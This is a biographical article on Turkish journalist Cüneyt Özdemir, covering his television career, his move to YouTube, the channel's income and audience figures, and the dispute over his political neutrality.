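# Cüneyt Özdemir: Turkish television journalist and YouTube commentator

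## Career in television and newspapers, 1992 to 2017

Cüneyt Özdemir, born in Ankara on 8 February 1970, is a Turkish journalist, presenter and producer who worked in mainstream television for about 25 years before making YouTube his main platform. He was among the five most watched Turkish journalists on YouTube in October 2024, according to a ranking in *The Unstoppable Popularity of Empty Chairs vs Unpopular People with Chairs*, an essay from SFB 1472, a research centre at the University of Siegen in Germany. All five had previously worked for mainstream outlets.

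Fame from television explains part of this. By early 2017 Özdemir already had six million Twitter followers, according to *Reporting from Turkey* (2017), Duke Today's account of his week as a visiting journalist at Duke University in the United States. Government influence over Turkish news explains much of the rest. Companies aligned with the government controlled nearly 85 percent of the country's news media, according to *How a YouTuber became the go-to news source in Turkey*, Soylu's profile for the news site Middle East Eye. Özdemir himself explained it to Soylu by saying that people are curious and want accurate news and different opinions.

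### 32. Gün and the first foreign assignments

Özdemir entered Ankara University in 1988 to study radio and television at its communication school, and took his first media jobs while still a student. Much of the detail about these years comes from Speaker Agency, which books him as a lecturer and so has an interest in presenting him well. According to its biography, he spent two months of 1991 on the Turkish-Iraqi border as a stringer (a freelancer hired by the job) and camera assistant for the American network NBC, while Iraqi Kurds were fleeing towards Turkey. The Gulf War had just ended, which probably explains why some summaries of his life call it his first major assignment.

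Özdemir's career proper began in 1992 on *32. Gün* ("32nd Day"), the foreign-affairs programme presented by Mehmet Ali Birand. *Gelenekselden Yeni Medyaya Geçiş Sürecinde İçerik Üretimi Sürecinin Dönüşümü* (Duran and Yeniceler, 2019), a study of his move from television to YouTube, says he started as a reporter and later held several posts, including editor-in-chief. Speaker Agency says he started as a reporter's assistant and directed the programme from 1994 while continuing to report. Duran and Yeniceler trace the investigative approach of his later television programmes to his years with Birand.

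In 1995 he moved to the private channel atv, where he directed the presenter Ali Kırca's political discussion programme for a year and had his own slot in the evening news, "Cüneyt's Magnifying Glass". Çolak and Zinderen's 2023 study of two Turkish news channels on YouTube, *YouTube Haberciliği Üzerine Dijital Etnografik Bir Araştırma ve Gazeteci Görüşleri*, confirms that he worked at atv but gives no date.

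Özdemir began reporting from abroad in 1996, when he covered the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah from the Lebanese-Israeli border, including the shelling of refugees at Qana. That year he also went to northern Iraq, where the Kurdish forces of Jalal Talabani and Masoud Barzani were at war with each other. He then went to Afghanistan. Speaker Agency says he was among the first reporters to enter Kabul when the Taliban captured it and gives the year as 1997, but the city fell in September 1996, so either he arrived later than the agency suggests or its date is wrong. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he returned to the region and reported on the Taliban from Karachi, Islamabad and Peshawar.

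His first book of reportage, *Commander's Suspicious Death* (İletişim, 1998), covers the plane crash that killed Eşref Bitlis, the commander of the Turkish gendarmerie, and the military investigation that followed.

### CNN Türk and 5N1K

CNN Türk, the Turkish affiliate of the American news network CNN, went on air on 11 October 1999. The Doğan group, a Turkish media company, launched it in partnership with Turner, CNN's parent company. Soylu calls Özdemir one of the channel's co-founders, and Speaker Agency says he was one of the five people who established it. He was a founder in the sense that he belonged to the team from Istanbul and Atlanta that built the newsroom and the schedule, but he did not own a share of the company or have an owner's power over the channel.

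Early in his time there, Özdemir stayed on air for 25 hours and 30 minutes as the year 2000 arrived across the world's time zones. Duran and Yeniceler report that he made live connections to 196 countries. That is more countries than the United Nations has members, so the count must include territories or be exaggerated. They treat the length of the broadcast as a record for Turkish television.

Later in 2000 he began 5N1K, the programme Turkish viewers most associate with him. The title is the Turkish form of journalism's "five Ws and one H". Five of the questions a reporter must answer begin with N in Turkish (what, where, when, how and why), and one, *kim* ("who"), begins with K. Özdemir produced the programme and anchored it live from the studio. He also appeared as the reporter in taped films from the field, over which he read a written commentary. This gave 5N1K a single recognisable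 voice, unlike an ordinary bulletin, which alternates between presenter and correspondent.

5N1K began as a daily programme and had become weekly by 2017. It is unclear how many editions Özdemir made. Speaker Agency says the programme reached its 3,000th edition in 2007, but there were only 2,922 days from the start of 2000 to the end of 2007, too few for a programme broadcast once a day to reach that total.

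Özdemir covered wars, party politics, sport and culture. He followed the Turkish team at the 2002 football World Cup in South Korea and Japan and reported on the 2004 Olympics in Athens. He also made documentaries for CNN Türk about the history of football in Turkey and people's love of cars. His studio interviews could be blunt. *Tarhan Erdem*, on CNN Türk's website, describes one in which the pollster of that name told viewers that Turkey was heading for disaster. Erdem owned the research company KONDA and wrote for the newspaper Radikal, and the channel put his verdict in the headline.

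Özdemir's reporting from Iraq in 2003 is the best documented of his foreign work. He went as an embedded journalist, living and travelling with a military unit, seeing the war from its side and depending on it for transport and safety. According to Speaker Agency, he spent a month with the American 4th Infantry and reached Baghdad after the city had fallen. Embedding gives journalists access but makes it harder to keep their distance from the unit, and the title of the book he published that year, *I Was With Them But I Wasn't From Them*, shows that he knew readers would ask about this.

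In 2006 he went to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, where the United States was holding prisoners from its war on terrorism, and prepared a special report on the base. The military sets the terms of such visits, much as it does for embedded reporters. He later wrote a book, *The Cage of Hell*, about the human-rights violations there.

Accounts differ on whom Özdemir interviewed in Libya in 2011. Speaker Agency credits him with the first interview with Muammar Gaddafi, the country's ruler, during the uprising against him. Other accounts of the same trip name the interviewee as the ruler's son, Saif al-Islam Gaddafi. The son seems much more likely, because the agency had an obvious motive to name the more famous man in a promotional biography, and no one had a motive to replace the ruler with his son.

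### Books and Dipnot

Özdemir has published about a dozen books, several of which continue his television work. *Talks Without Ratings* appeared in 2000, and *Maiden's Tower Legend* (2001) accompanied a documentary about the Istanbul landmark. *Agency of High Affairs* (2009) is about the intelligence department of the Turkish police. *A Nation Is Standing* (2016) collects testimonies from the night of 15 July 2016, when part of the army attempted a coup and soldiers forced CNN Türk off the air. Others are essays or poems.

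He also had a production company, Dipnot, which made 5N1K, documentaries, advertisements and promotional films for companies. Some accounts say Dipnot was founded in 2008 but also credit it with *Sağır Oda* ("The Deaf Room"), a television series from 2006 and 2007. Özdemir worked as a producer on that series, and later biographies most likely attributed his own credit to the company. Speaker Agency dates the Dipnot news portal, which also led to a digital magazine, to 2011.

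Through his company, Dipnot, Özdemir had his own team, whereas a salaried presenter dropped by a channel loses his programme and usually his camera crew. Duran and Yeniceler found that some of his later YouTube videos used the same cameraman as 5N1K, and they count the YouTube channel among Dipnot's productions.

### Radikal and the Kanal D news

From 2011 Özdemir also wrote five columns a week for the newspaper Radikal. They covered Turkish politics, Europe and the Middle East, and popular culture, roughly the same mix as 5N1K. In a blog post for the Hürriyet Daily News, *Radikal newspaper curtsies goodbye and takes leave from Turkey's sick sector*, Özçer called Radikal arguably the most important Turkish newspaper to take an openly rights-based view while still mattering to the general public. Radikal printed its last issue on 21 June 2014 and became a website. That year Özdemir ended his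 column with a piece titled "Elveda Radikal" ("Farewell, Radikal") and published a book, *The Country That Has Lost Its Joy*.

On 28 October 2014 he announced that he was leaving CNN Türk to present the evening news on Kanal D, a general entertainment channel with a much broader audience than a news station. He presented his first bulletin on 3 November. Kanal D announced his departure on 7 August 2015, and he returned to CNN Türk and 5N1K.

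These moves were less dramatic than they look, because the Doğan group owned Radikal, Kanal D and CNN Türk, and its journalists routinely moved between its outlets. Hande Fırat, for instance, began at Kanal D, joined CNN Türk in its first year and then took over the Ankara bureau of Hürriyet, the group's main newspaper (Hürriyet Daily News, *CNN Türk’s Fırat appointed Hürriyet’s new Ankara bureau chief*). The arrangement gave Özdemir a daily column and a television programme at the same time. It also meant that for most of his career one owner's relations with the government bore on all his work.

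### Owners and the government

Özdemir described how that pressure works when he spoke at Duke in February 2017, when he was broadcasting for CNN Türk from New York. He said media owners often depend on government contracts, which President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government awards in return for favourable coverage. An owner who could lose contracts has enough reason to restrain his own editors without orders from a censor.

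Özdemir told Duke Today that Turkey still had 700 columnists and dozens of news channels, as it had a decade earlier, but that Erdoğan's supporters had replaced all the people working there. "All" was an exaggeration, as his own programme showed. Still, he was right that the number of outlets is a poor measure of how much variety of opinion a country has.

In the Duke talks, Özdemir argued that Erdoğan and Donald Trump, then in his first weeks as American president, used similar methods, above all in calling the mainstream press an opposition party that invents its news. He thought factual reporting loses its audience on both sides as a result, because government supporters stop believing reporters and opponents stop believing anything the government says. He saw an older habit of fear beneath this distrust, between Turks and Kurds and between religious communities. He blamed that fear mainly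 on laws that no longer made people feel safe, and partly on long custom and a weak economy. He expected Turkey's secular traditions to survive.

He spoke from some experience, since by his account politicians had attacked him in public statements and internet trolls had set up more than a hundred fake Facebook pages in his name during the crackdown after the 2016 coup attempt. The same week as his remarks, he showed an audience at Duke his documentary about the coup attempt.

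CNN Türk had given in to pressure well before then, under the Doğan group. In the early hours of 2 June 2013, while CNN International showed live pictures of the Gezi Park protests in Istanbul, CNN Türk broadcast a documentary about penguins. The channel cut Enver Aysever's interview programme to one day a week and then dropped it, according to Bianet's *CNN Türk Removes Enver Aysever’s Critical Show*. Aysever put this down to his refusal to ask "rehearsed" questions. In 2017, Özdemir's colleague Cansu Çamlıbel told Soylu that she and Özdemir had orders not to cover a sanctions trial in New York. Özdemir then followed the trial on YouTube.

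The group sold its media holdings, including CNN Türk, Kanal D and Hürriyet, to the pro-government Demirören Group in 2018. The loss of independence had begun before the sale. When Yetkin (2018) announced that October that he was leaving the Hürriyet organisation, he wrote that conditions had been driving him out for some time and that the new owner was not his main reason. The sale replaced an owner under pressure with one that supported the government. Tahiroğlu (2022), in *Media in Turkey*, considers this kind of ownership the fundamental problem of the country's press, because it gives the government indirect control over most outlets.

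Complaints about CNN Türk's political coverage grew sharper after the sale. During the 2019 local elections, critics accused it of being hostile to opposition politicians and of cutting to advertisements when guests criticised the government. In February 2020 the Republican People's Party, the main opposition party, began a boycott to protest against one-sided coverage. It kept its politicians out of the channel's debates, which made them more one-sided.

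Özdemir stayed on for a while under the new owner. Soylu writes that he moved to new media in 2017 after more than thirty years in television, but this overstates both the length of his television career and how sharply he broke with it. Duran and Yeniceler found that in 2019 he was still preparing and presenting 5N1K, on Saturdays at 8 p.m., alongside his YouTube broadcasts. It is unclear when the programme ended or when he left it.

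## How the YouTube channel began and how it works

Özdemir opened his YouTube channel on 13 December 2010, but it was a sideline to his television work until the end of 2017, when it became his main platform. Duran and Yeniceler found that the channel's playlists mixed his television work with videos he made only for YouTube. In 2022 its most-watched video, with 4.8 million views, was still a 2013 upload about what Erdoğan, then prime minister, thought of the court cases against him.

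### The Zarrab trial

In November 2017 a court in New York began trying Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a senior official of the Turkish state bank Halkbank, for evading American sanctions on Iran. Turks know the case, United States v. Atilla, as the Zarrab trial, after the star witness, Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian gold trader with ties to Erdoğan's family. Zarrab made damaging allegations in his testimony against senior Turkish leaders, including current and former ministers, and Soylu writes that Turkish news channels were careful about what they reported and how they worded it.

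Özdemir was still in New York, presenting 5N1K. Çamlıbel, then Hürriyet's Washington correspondent, recalls that the instruction not to cover the trial demoralised Özdemir. By her account, YouTube was her idea. She had seen amateurs broadcasting outside the courthouse to audiences of thousands, and told him that someone with his television experience could do much better.

He started on 29 November 2017 with a phone. He had no tripod or microphone, so he asked friends to hold the phone. He followed the hearings in the courtroom and explained them to viewers in Turkey, usually from the street outside. Traffic noise and weak mobile connections often spoiled the sound, so he and his viewers settled on a nonsense word, "Çikinova", which viewers typed in the live chat when they could hear him properly. Duran and Yeniceler count 82 parts in the series, the last from September 2018.

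Özdemir had a great advantage over the amateurs because he could send his millions of Twitter followers to the broadcasts. He told Soylu that he was soon reaching more than 50,000 people a day, and that high-ranking officials of the ruling party called to congratulate him because they wanted accurate information too. Özdemir is the only source for those calls, but it is plausible that officials were watching, since the testimony concerned their colleagues and Turkish television covered little of it.

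Interest in the trial did not last. By May 2019 the first video had 351,515 views and the last had 59,055. The first had been online ten months longer, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it. To keep his audience, Özdemir needed something he could do every day.

Özdemir made a series of 58 videos called "Chasing the Agenda in the Streets of New York", in which he walked with his phone on a selfie stick and talked about Turkish news, the neighbourhood he was passing through and whatever interrupted him. He joked about the street noise, which a television crew would have tried to keep out. He left out the written voice-over and on-screen captions of television news. He also answered comments, laughed a great deal and sometimes swore. Duran and Yeniceler think this manner made viewers feel close to him, as if he were confiding in them.

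In a broadcast on 25 May 2019, Özdemir said he had made about 100 of these videos in nine months. He boasted that one of them drew a larger audience than several news channels combined, but said the work was not yet making money.

### News that television left out

The channel's best-known broadcast came in November 2020, after Berat Albayrak, Erdoğan's son-in-law and the minister of treasury and finance, announced his resignation in a letter on Instagram. According to Soylu, no major television channel mentioned it for 24 hours, not even those that usually criticised the government. On 9 November Özdemir went live to discuss the background to the resignation with several guests, including a pro-government columnist close to the Albayrak family. At 3 a.m. more than 150,000 people were still watching, and the total audience passed one million.

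Özdemir gave people a place to hear the story discussed with a guest who knew the family. He did not break the story, since anyone could read the letter on Instagram. The smaller audience figure is more impressive because it means 150,000 people were watching at once in the middle of the night. The total probably counts everyone who opened the video, however briefly, and may count some people twice.

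After this, people in trouble began to seek him out. Sezgin Baran Korkmaz, a fugitive businessman accused of laundering tens of millions of dollars, asked to come on the programme and give his side. More than half a million people watched the interview, and Turkish broadcasters and news sites used clips from it. Ministers, opposition leaders and members of parliament also appeared, as did experts with little or no following.

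A presenter who reacts live to serious accusations has to talk before he has had time to check them. This weakness showed in the channel's most-watched video of 2021 and early 2022. Sedat Peker, a mafia leader, was publishing videos full of allegations, and on 23 May 2021 Özdemir commented live on the seventh. The broadcast had almost 1.7 million views. Çolak and Zinderen sorted the 100 most popular comments beneath it and found that the largest group, 13 of them, expressed dislike, mostly because Özdemir had not prepared or looked into the claims. Another four complained that he was only repeating what Peker had said. These are few comments, and commenters are not typical viewers, but the complaint is fair.

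### Programmes and staff

Çolak and Zinderen give the most detailed description of the channel, as it was in 2022. They used digital ethnography, studying an online community by taking part in it. They subscribed to the channels of Özdemir and Nevşin Mengü, another former CNN Türk journalist, and followed both from 1 January 2021 to 31 May 2022. They watched the videos, joined the live broadcasts and paid for membership to see what members received. On the last day they asked viewers questions in the live chats. They also interviewed ten reporters from mainstream media about YouTube as a place for journalism.

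The researchers' observations of the channel are more useful than their interviews. Only 16 viewers of the two channels answered the questions, and not all of them seriously. During Özdemir's broadcast, he or a moderator temporarily blocked one of the researchers from commenting. Seven of the ten reporters worked for the state news agency Anadolu or the state broadcaster TRT.

The main programme was "Cüneyt Özdemir ile Gündem" ("The Agenda with Cüneyt Özdemir"), in which he discussed the day's events, usually live and from a studio. Its 592 videos made up almost half of those featured on the channel's home page and included most of the popular ones. Viewers commented as he spoke, and some of their comments appeared on the screen. In its description, the channel offers commentary that is both "funny" and "extremely serious", and Çolak and Zinderen found that he commented more than he reported.

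The other series were much smaller. In "Cüneyt Yolda" ("Cüneyt on the Road"), which had 51 videos, he broadcast from cities such as Gaziantep, Berlin and Miami. "Çözüm Önerisi" ("Proposed Solution"), which had 26 videos, dealt mostly with politics and the economy, and its most popular edition was a live broadcast from Ukraine during the Russian invasion. Elif Dürüst presented a series on the arts and Elif Çetin one on trends. The channel also had interviews with chief executives, a series on cryptocurrency and ten documentaries, including one on Vladimir Putin's rule that had 630,224 views. Elections, including the 2020 votes in Northern Cyprus and the United States, had their own playlists.

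Shorts were still a minor part of the channel. It had 403 of them, mostly on current news. The most popular, about a healing recipe from the president, had 305,843 views, less than a fifth as many as the live broadcast on Peker.

Özdemir told Soylu that he and his team follow the day's events and "look for the topics that have the buzz". Other journalists on YouTube work in much the same way. For *Journalist YouTubers* (2025), Ertuna and Aşik interviewed 14 Turkish journalists who had moved there from mainstream media. The interviewees are anonymous, but the largest channel had 602,000 followers, fewer than Özdemir has, so he was not among them. Many of them searched Google Trends and X for popular subjects, went live at the same hour every day and wrote more sensational titles than they wanted to. They did this to get YouTube's system to recommend their videos, although none of them knew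 how it worked.

Ertuna and Aşik also cite a study by Uzunoğlu of 810 video titles from the top three Turkish journalists on YouTube, who probably include Özdemir. Uzunoğlu classed 72 percent of the titles as negative or highly negative.

A journalist who covers what people are already talking about will tend to neglect subjects that nobody is discussing yet. This matters less in Turkey than elsewhere, because people there often talk about subjects that television avoids. The Zarrab trial and the Albayrak resignation were both popular subjects that the main channels barely covered for a time. Özdemir could serve the public and reach a large audience by covering them.

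In early 2021 Özdemir had 11 editors, reporters and technicians working from a small apartment in Istanbul. Few of his competitors have a comparable staff. The journalists whom Ertuna and Aşik interviewed had one or two assistants at most, and complained that accounts, paperwork and the search for sponsors left them less time for journalism. Özdemir's team enabled him to broadcast daily and still travel and produce documentaries.

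### Income

The channel began without advertising. As the audience grew, Özdemir started collecting donations through Patreon, a website where supporters pay creators directly. He wrote in his appeal there that journalism had become trapped between businessmen and politicians, and that he wanted his audience to be his only boss.

Özdemir told Soylu in early 2021 that he was grateful for the donations but that they were not enough. By then he had several other sources of income. YouTube paid him by the number of views, and he had a similar deal with Facebook, where he broadcast at the same time. He also interrupted his newscasts to present advertisements himself, and said that he was "very picky" about them and open with viewers. Companies sponsored whole series too, including one on the arts paid for by the online retailer Hepsiburada. He also sold news items in the metaverse, a virtual online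 world.

With this mixture, no single advertiser has the power over him that CNN Türk's owner had. But Özdemir both sells advertisements and reports the news on this channel, jobs that newspapers and television companies usually give to different people. Viewers therefore have to trust that he would report bad news about a sponsor.

He also depends on YouTube, where a channel that covers wars risks losing views and advertisers. One of the journalists Ertuna and Aşik interviewed said that videos with "Gaza" in the title got fewer views than usual and triggered warnings that advertisers might stay away.

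Viewers can also buy highlighted messages and stickers during live broadcasts or take out a monthly membership, which had five levels in 2022.

| Level | Lira per month |
|---|---|
| First step | 2.50 |
| Second zone | 10 |
| Third zone | 60 |
| Team of stars | 350 |
| Squad command | 650 |

The cheapest level gave members special emojis for the chat and a badge that changed colour the longer they stayed. Those who paid more could have their messages featured in live broadcasts or make contact through social media. Members at the top level could attend broadcasts in the audience.

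Çolak and Zinderen object that these levels divide viewers by what they can afford. But they also report that members received no news that other viewers didn't, which makes the objection less serious. The members' playlist contained four videos of less than a minute each, about such things as planning meetings and a members' get-together. Members were supporting the channel and getting a little closer to its presenter. The objection applies better to Mengü's channel, where members paid for analysis of the foreign press and for stories that others had missed.

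Soylu lists Özdemir's sources of income but gives no sums, and the size of the channel is not a good basis for estimating them. Of the journalists Ertuna and Aşik interviewed, one with 602,000 followers reported earning about $10,000 a month from YouTube, while another with 348,000 reported between $15,000 and $20,000.

### The size of the audience

The channel grew fastest between 2019 and 2022. More than three-quarters of the views it had collected by 2022 came in those three years.

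| Date | Subscribers | Videos | Views since 2010 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 528,612 | 2,599 | 78 million | Duran and Yeniceler |
| 2022 | 1.31 million | 3,430 | 332 million | Çolak and Zinderen |
| January 2025 | 1.67 million | about 8,090 | not given | vidIQ |

The last row comes from *Cüneyt Özdemir YouTube Channel Stats*, a page by the YouTube analytics company vidIQ. Subscriber growth had slowed by then, but the number of videos had more than doubled in under three years. A daily programme cannot account for more than 4,600 new videos, so many of them must have been Shorts.

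Since October 2024 the magazine Marketing Türkiye and the media monitor MTM have ranked Turkish journalists in a monthly YouTube Rating Report. The first edition, Marketing Türkiye's *YouTube’da reytingi en yüksek gazeteci kim?*, ranked Özdemir first by subscribers, with more than 1.6 million at the end of August 2024. It excluded television programmes and channels on which several journalists produce material, even channels named after one journalist. Özdemir's channel has had other presenters, so that rule, read strictly, might have excluded him.

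Fatih Altaylı, a veteran journalist who had gained a million subscribers in about a year, led in views every month from October 2024 to January 2025, according to Marketing Türkiye (2025). Özdemir was second in December, with 5.5 million more views than in November, and third in January. Marketing Türkiye's *Aralık ayının reyting şampiyonu gazetecileri* (2025) notes that Shorts strongly affected the December totals.

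In June 2025 the authorities arrested Altaylı over remarks in a live broadcast and accused him of threatening the president. He said they had taken his words out of context. Özdemir was the most-watched journalist in July 2026, with 29.3 million views, and *Temmuz Ayının En Çok İzlenen Gazetecilerinde Cüneyt Özdemir Zirvede* (Kaya, 2026) noted how far Altaylı had fallen since before his imprisonment. The state's treatment of his main rival therefore contributed to Özdemir's rise to the top.

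He was first again in October 2026, with 32,028,362 views, about 13 percent fewer than in September. Özlem Gürses came second with 25.8 million and Altaylı third with 16.3 million. Medya Günlüğü's *En çok izlenen gazeteciler* (2026) also gives separate results for Shorts and horizontal videos. Shorts brought Özdemir 23.1 million views, about 72 percent of his total, but he was only fourth in horizontal videos, behind Gürses, Serdar Akinan and Altaylı. Without Shorts, he had about 8.9 million views, compared with 11.7 million for Gürses.

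The total counts every play of a channel's videos during the month, including old ones, but not how many people watched or for how long. Someone who swipes through ten Shorts in a few minutes can add ten views, while someone who watches a whole evening broadcast adds one. Özdemir's lead therefore shows that his clips circulate more widely than anyone else's, but the figures for horizontal videos suggest that three of his competitors have larger audiences for their programmes.

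His 8.9 million horizontal views still come to nearly 290,000 a day. The 500,000 daily viewers that Soylu reported in early 2021 included Facebook and other platforms, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that his main audience has shrunk.

Özdemir also had the most likes and comments in October, with 539,574. Gürses had only slightly fewer, despite having 6 million fewer views. Özdemir's figure was 15 percent lower than in July, although he had more views in October. He and Altaylı each gained about 10,000 subscribers in October, though Altaylı had half as many views.

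## The dispute over his editorial position

In early 2021 Özdemir told Soylu that he was trying to be "a mainstream voice, someone that sits in the middle", who presents everything without prejudice and takes no side. On his channel's page he also describes his commentary as free and independent. That is a separate claim, since an independent journalist can still be partisan, and an employer can order a journalist to stay neutral.

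### Independent of whom?

Since leaving CNN Türk, Özdemir has been independent of any employer, so no boss can order him to ignore a trial. He still had a television job to lose when he covered the Zarrab case, which makes those broadcasts braver.

He is less independent of the government. Officials can no longer put pressure on him through an owner who wants public contracts, but they can still act against him directly. Taner Doğan, an academic who has written a book on the political messaging of Erdoğan and his party, told Soylu that Erdoğan introduced a social media law in 2020 to control the narrative online and limit free speech. The authorities arrested Altaylı in 2025 over remarks in a live broadcast, which is also Özdemir's usual format. In October 2026 journalists planned protests across Turkey against the arrest of colleagues, the appointment of trustees to run media companies and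 the blocking of news sites, according to Medya Günlüğü's *Gazeteciler meydanlara çıkıyor* (2026). Anyone who comments live on Turkish politics every day therefore has good reason to hold back, though none of this shows that Özdemir does.

He also depends on advertisers, though on many at once. Çolak and Zinderen conclude that his and Mengü's channels do not fully qualify as alternative media, partly because they have advertising, sponsorship and paid membership. The term refers to outlets that reject commercial aims and give a voice to people whom the mainstream leaves out. That standard would exclude almost any newsroom that pays its staff from advertising. None of the critics Soylu quotes accuses Özdemir of changing a story for a sponsor.

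The real argument is about whether he is independent of Turkey's political camps.

### The critics and his reply

Several journalists told Soylu anonymously that Özdemir avoids strong stands against the government and placates it by praising Erdoğan's achievements on highways and health care. Some of them may be his competitors. The serious part of their complaint is the lack of strong criticism, since praising a highway isn't bias if the highway is good. His coverage of the Zarrab trial and the Albayrak resignation doesn't refute that complaint, because a journalist can discuss at length stories that embarrass the government without saying who should be held accountable.

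Taner Doğan thinks Özdemir's messaging is neither balanced nor independent, because Özdemir mainly wants to reach young people without irritating ruling party officials. These young people come from conservative families or are still looking for a political identity. In Doğan's view, Özdemir speaks to them in the language of popular culture, and even his criticism of the government comes across as entertaining and constructive.

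This describes Özdemir's style well, but the claim about his motive is harder to support. A presenter who wants young conservatives to keep watching will avoid harsh attacks on Erdoğan whether or not he cares what officials think. Some of his choices also seem odd for someone anxious to please officials. One of the channel's documentaries is about LGBT people, whom Erdoğan's government has often attacked. Çolak and Zinderen note that the mainstream media do not cover them.

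Çamlıbel is more sympathetic. She told Soylu that Özdemir was trying something experimental for Turkish journalism, and that his wish to be neutral could be good for the country. But she added that, given the situation in Turkey, "being super neutral might not be the best approach".

There is a strong case for her doubt. Where companies aligned with the government control most of the news media, a presenter who treats both sides equally does not make overall coverage more balanced, because his viewers can hear the government's side almost everywhere else. But a channel that openly supports the opposition will mostly reach people who already agree with it, whereas a government supporter may listen to bad news about a minister from a presenter who does not insult the president. Which matters more depends on how many government supporters watch Özdemir, and the published audience figures do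 not show how his viewers vote.

Özdemir told Soylu that he did not see the criticisms as attacks and that they sounded "like compliments and endorsements". This is a fair answer to people who want him to join the opposition, but it does not address Taner Doğan's view that he already leans toward the government.

### News and comment

The channel's logo is a white quotation mark on a red background. Its designers explained in a January 2022 broadcast that the mark stands for passing material on as it is, without manipulation or bias. That does not fit Özdemir's programmes, which are mostly comment. Çolak and Zinderen conclude that the boundary between news and comment has disappeared, and consider this bad for journalism. They found no manipulation in the pictures and videos he used.

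Özdemir, like Mengü, mostly interprets the news, and his channel's description shows that he does not hide this. It becomes a problem when people first learn of an event from him, as Soylu says many did with the Albayrak resignation, because they have to separate the established facts from his opinions while he is still talking.

A television presenter's authority comes partly from the channel and its editors and correspondents. On YouTube, Özdemir chooses and interprets the subjects himself, so viewers who believe him are relying on his judgment alone. Comments under his videos often praise him as funny and sincere, but he can be sincere and still be wrong, and viewers who feel they know him because of his informal style may be slower to notice his mistakes.

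He does at least cover politicians from both camps. Çolak and Zinderen list playlists devoted to Erdoğan and his nationalist ally Devlet Bahçeli, and others devoted to Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, then the leader of the main opposition party, and Selahattin Demirtaş, an imprisoned Kurdish politician. The most commented-on video in their study period, with 3,765 comments, was about Ali Babacan, a former minister under Erdoğan who had founded an opposition party. Its title refers to Babacan's regret at not having spoken out in time. The playlists are good evidence that Özdemir does not exclude either side, though they show little about how he treats each.

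### What viewers and other journalists think

More comments under Özdemir's Peker broadcast expressed dislike than approval. Çolak and Zinderen also sorted 100 comments under Mengü's most-watched video and found her viewers less critical. Eighteen comments approved of the content, and another 15 compared her work, or online journalism in general, with the mainstream media. Seven called her brave, fearless or honest, and five alluded to the arrest of journalists.

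The comparison is less damaging to Özdemir than it looks, because the two videos were so different. Mengü's covered famous reversals in Turkish domestic and foreign policy. Çolak and Zinderen describe it as criticism of the government, and it probably attracted people who wanted to hear that. In Özdemir's video, he reacted live to a mafia leader's accusations. One video from each channel is too little to show which presenter viewers trust more.

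Most of the viewers who answered the researchers' questions in the live chats said they used YouTube because they did not trust the mainstream media or did not want to hear praise for any party. This is the audience a presenter in the middle would hope for. Only a handful of the answers were about Özdemir:

- One viewer said he tries to be objective, but that his objectivity is debatable.
- Another found his channel the closest to objective.
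- A third liked the fact that he is nobody's hero and still gets very large audiences to listen.
- A fourth said that he can criticise the opposition too when necessary.
- A fifth placed him at the celebrity-news end of journalism.
- A sixth followed him because other leading journalists do not make programmes like his.

Two of these six viewers mentioned objectivity, one of them doubtfully, and one mentioned criticism of the opposition. Çolak and Zinderen therefore overstate the result when they conclude that most of the answers praised his objectivity and his willingness to criticise the opposition. People who watch a live broadcast and join its chat are also likely to be fans.

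The ten reporters in the study spoke about YouTube as a whole and gave no opinion of Özdemir. All had a generally favourable view of the platform, and six saw it as an alternative to television. They all worried about accuracy and ethics, mainly because amateurs can publish news without checking it. Özdemir is a professional journalist, but some of his viewers made the same complaint about the Peker broadcast.

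Two of the ten wanted a law to make up for YouTube's weak supervision. Such a law might reduce false news, but it would also give the government another way to control journalists who had moved to YouTube to escape it.

### The quarrels of 2026

In the summer of 2026 Özdemir repeatedly criticised the opposition, and pro-government outlets readily repeated his criticism. In July he compared recent foreign-policy statements by the opposition leader Özgür Özel and asked how two of them could be reconciled, according to *Cüneyt Özdemir'den Özgür Özel'e dış politika eleştirisi* (2026) in Yeni Akit, an Islamist newspaper that supports the government. Pointing out a politician's contradictions is ordinary journalism, and Mengü's most popular video similarly pointed out changes of policy.

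His tone was harsher in August. The pro-government site Haber7 published a clip in which he described the opposition as helpless and mocked several people its supporters admire. He complained that people who live on social media were becoming the opposition's stars. Haber7 ran the clip under the headline *Gazeteci Cüneyt Özdemir muhalefetin içler acısı halini gözler önüne serdi* ("Journalist Cüneyt Özdemir exposed the opposition's pitiful state") (Akça, 2026).

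Most of the other clips were about the peace process with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which began its armed campaign against the Turkish state in 1984. The government calls the process "Terror-Free Turkey". Özdemir supports it and is impatient with people who don't. On 24 August, Haber7 described his answer to critics of the process and its draft framework law as a slap in the face. The headline of *Özdemir'den barışı beğenmeyenlere tokat gibi cevap* (Ulu, 2026) quoted him as saying that people who do not know the 1990s are doing the talking.

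Three days later the site showed him criticising the journalist Deniz Zeyrek, who had doubted that fighters in Syria were laying down their arms. Özdemir complained that Zeyrek was still not satisfied even though an organisation had dissolved itself, as Akça reported in *Gazeteci Cüneyt Özdemir'de örgütün lağvedilmesini beğenmeyenlere tepki gösterdi* (2026). In September he said that terrorism was over and development should begin, and called the intellectuals who disliked the peace *yavşak*, a vulgar word meaning roughly "slimy", according to Yeni Akit's *Cüneyt Özdemir Terörsüz Türkiye’yi yorumladı* (2026).

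Supporting the peace process does not make Özdemir pro-government. The main pro-Kurdish party supports it too, and he was already talking about the fear between Turks and Kurds at Duke in 2017. He also has some right to bring up the 1990s, because he reported on the region's Kurdish conflicts at the time, but that experience does not show whether a particular law is well drafted. Scepticism about the process is also reasonable, because an earlier one collapsed in 2015 and the fighting resumed.

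The clips are poor evidence of his overall balance, because Haber7 and Yeni Akit choose what suits them and would have little reason to circulate an attack on Erdoğan. Only a review of his full programmes would show how often he criticises each side. Taner Doğan described Özdemir's criticism of the government as gentle and entertaining, and the clips do show him speaking more harshly about the opposition. If he still treats the government that gently, he is not neutral between the two sides.

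Özdemir's quarrel with Berk Esen, an academic at Sabancı University, drew the most criticism. Esen had criticised Özdemir's posts about the framework law and advised him not to tweet on the subject. According to Eğin's Habertürk column *Akademi ve şöhret* (2026), Özdemir responded with a tirade that began "Who are you?" He also called Esen a "sham academic". Eğin, who says he would trust Özdemir with his life although they have drifted apart, describes Esen as an opponent of the peace opening. Altaylı says only that Esen held a different view of the law, which someone who wants peace could also hold.

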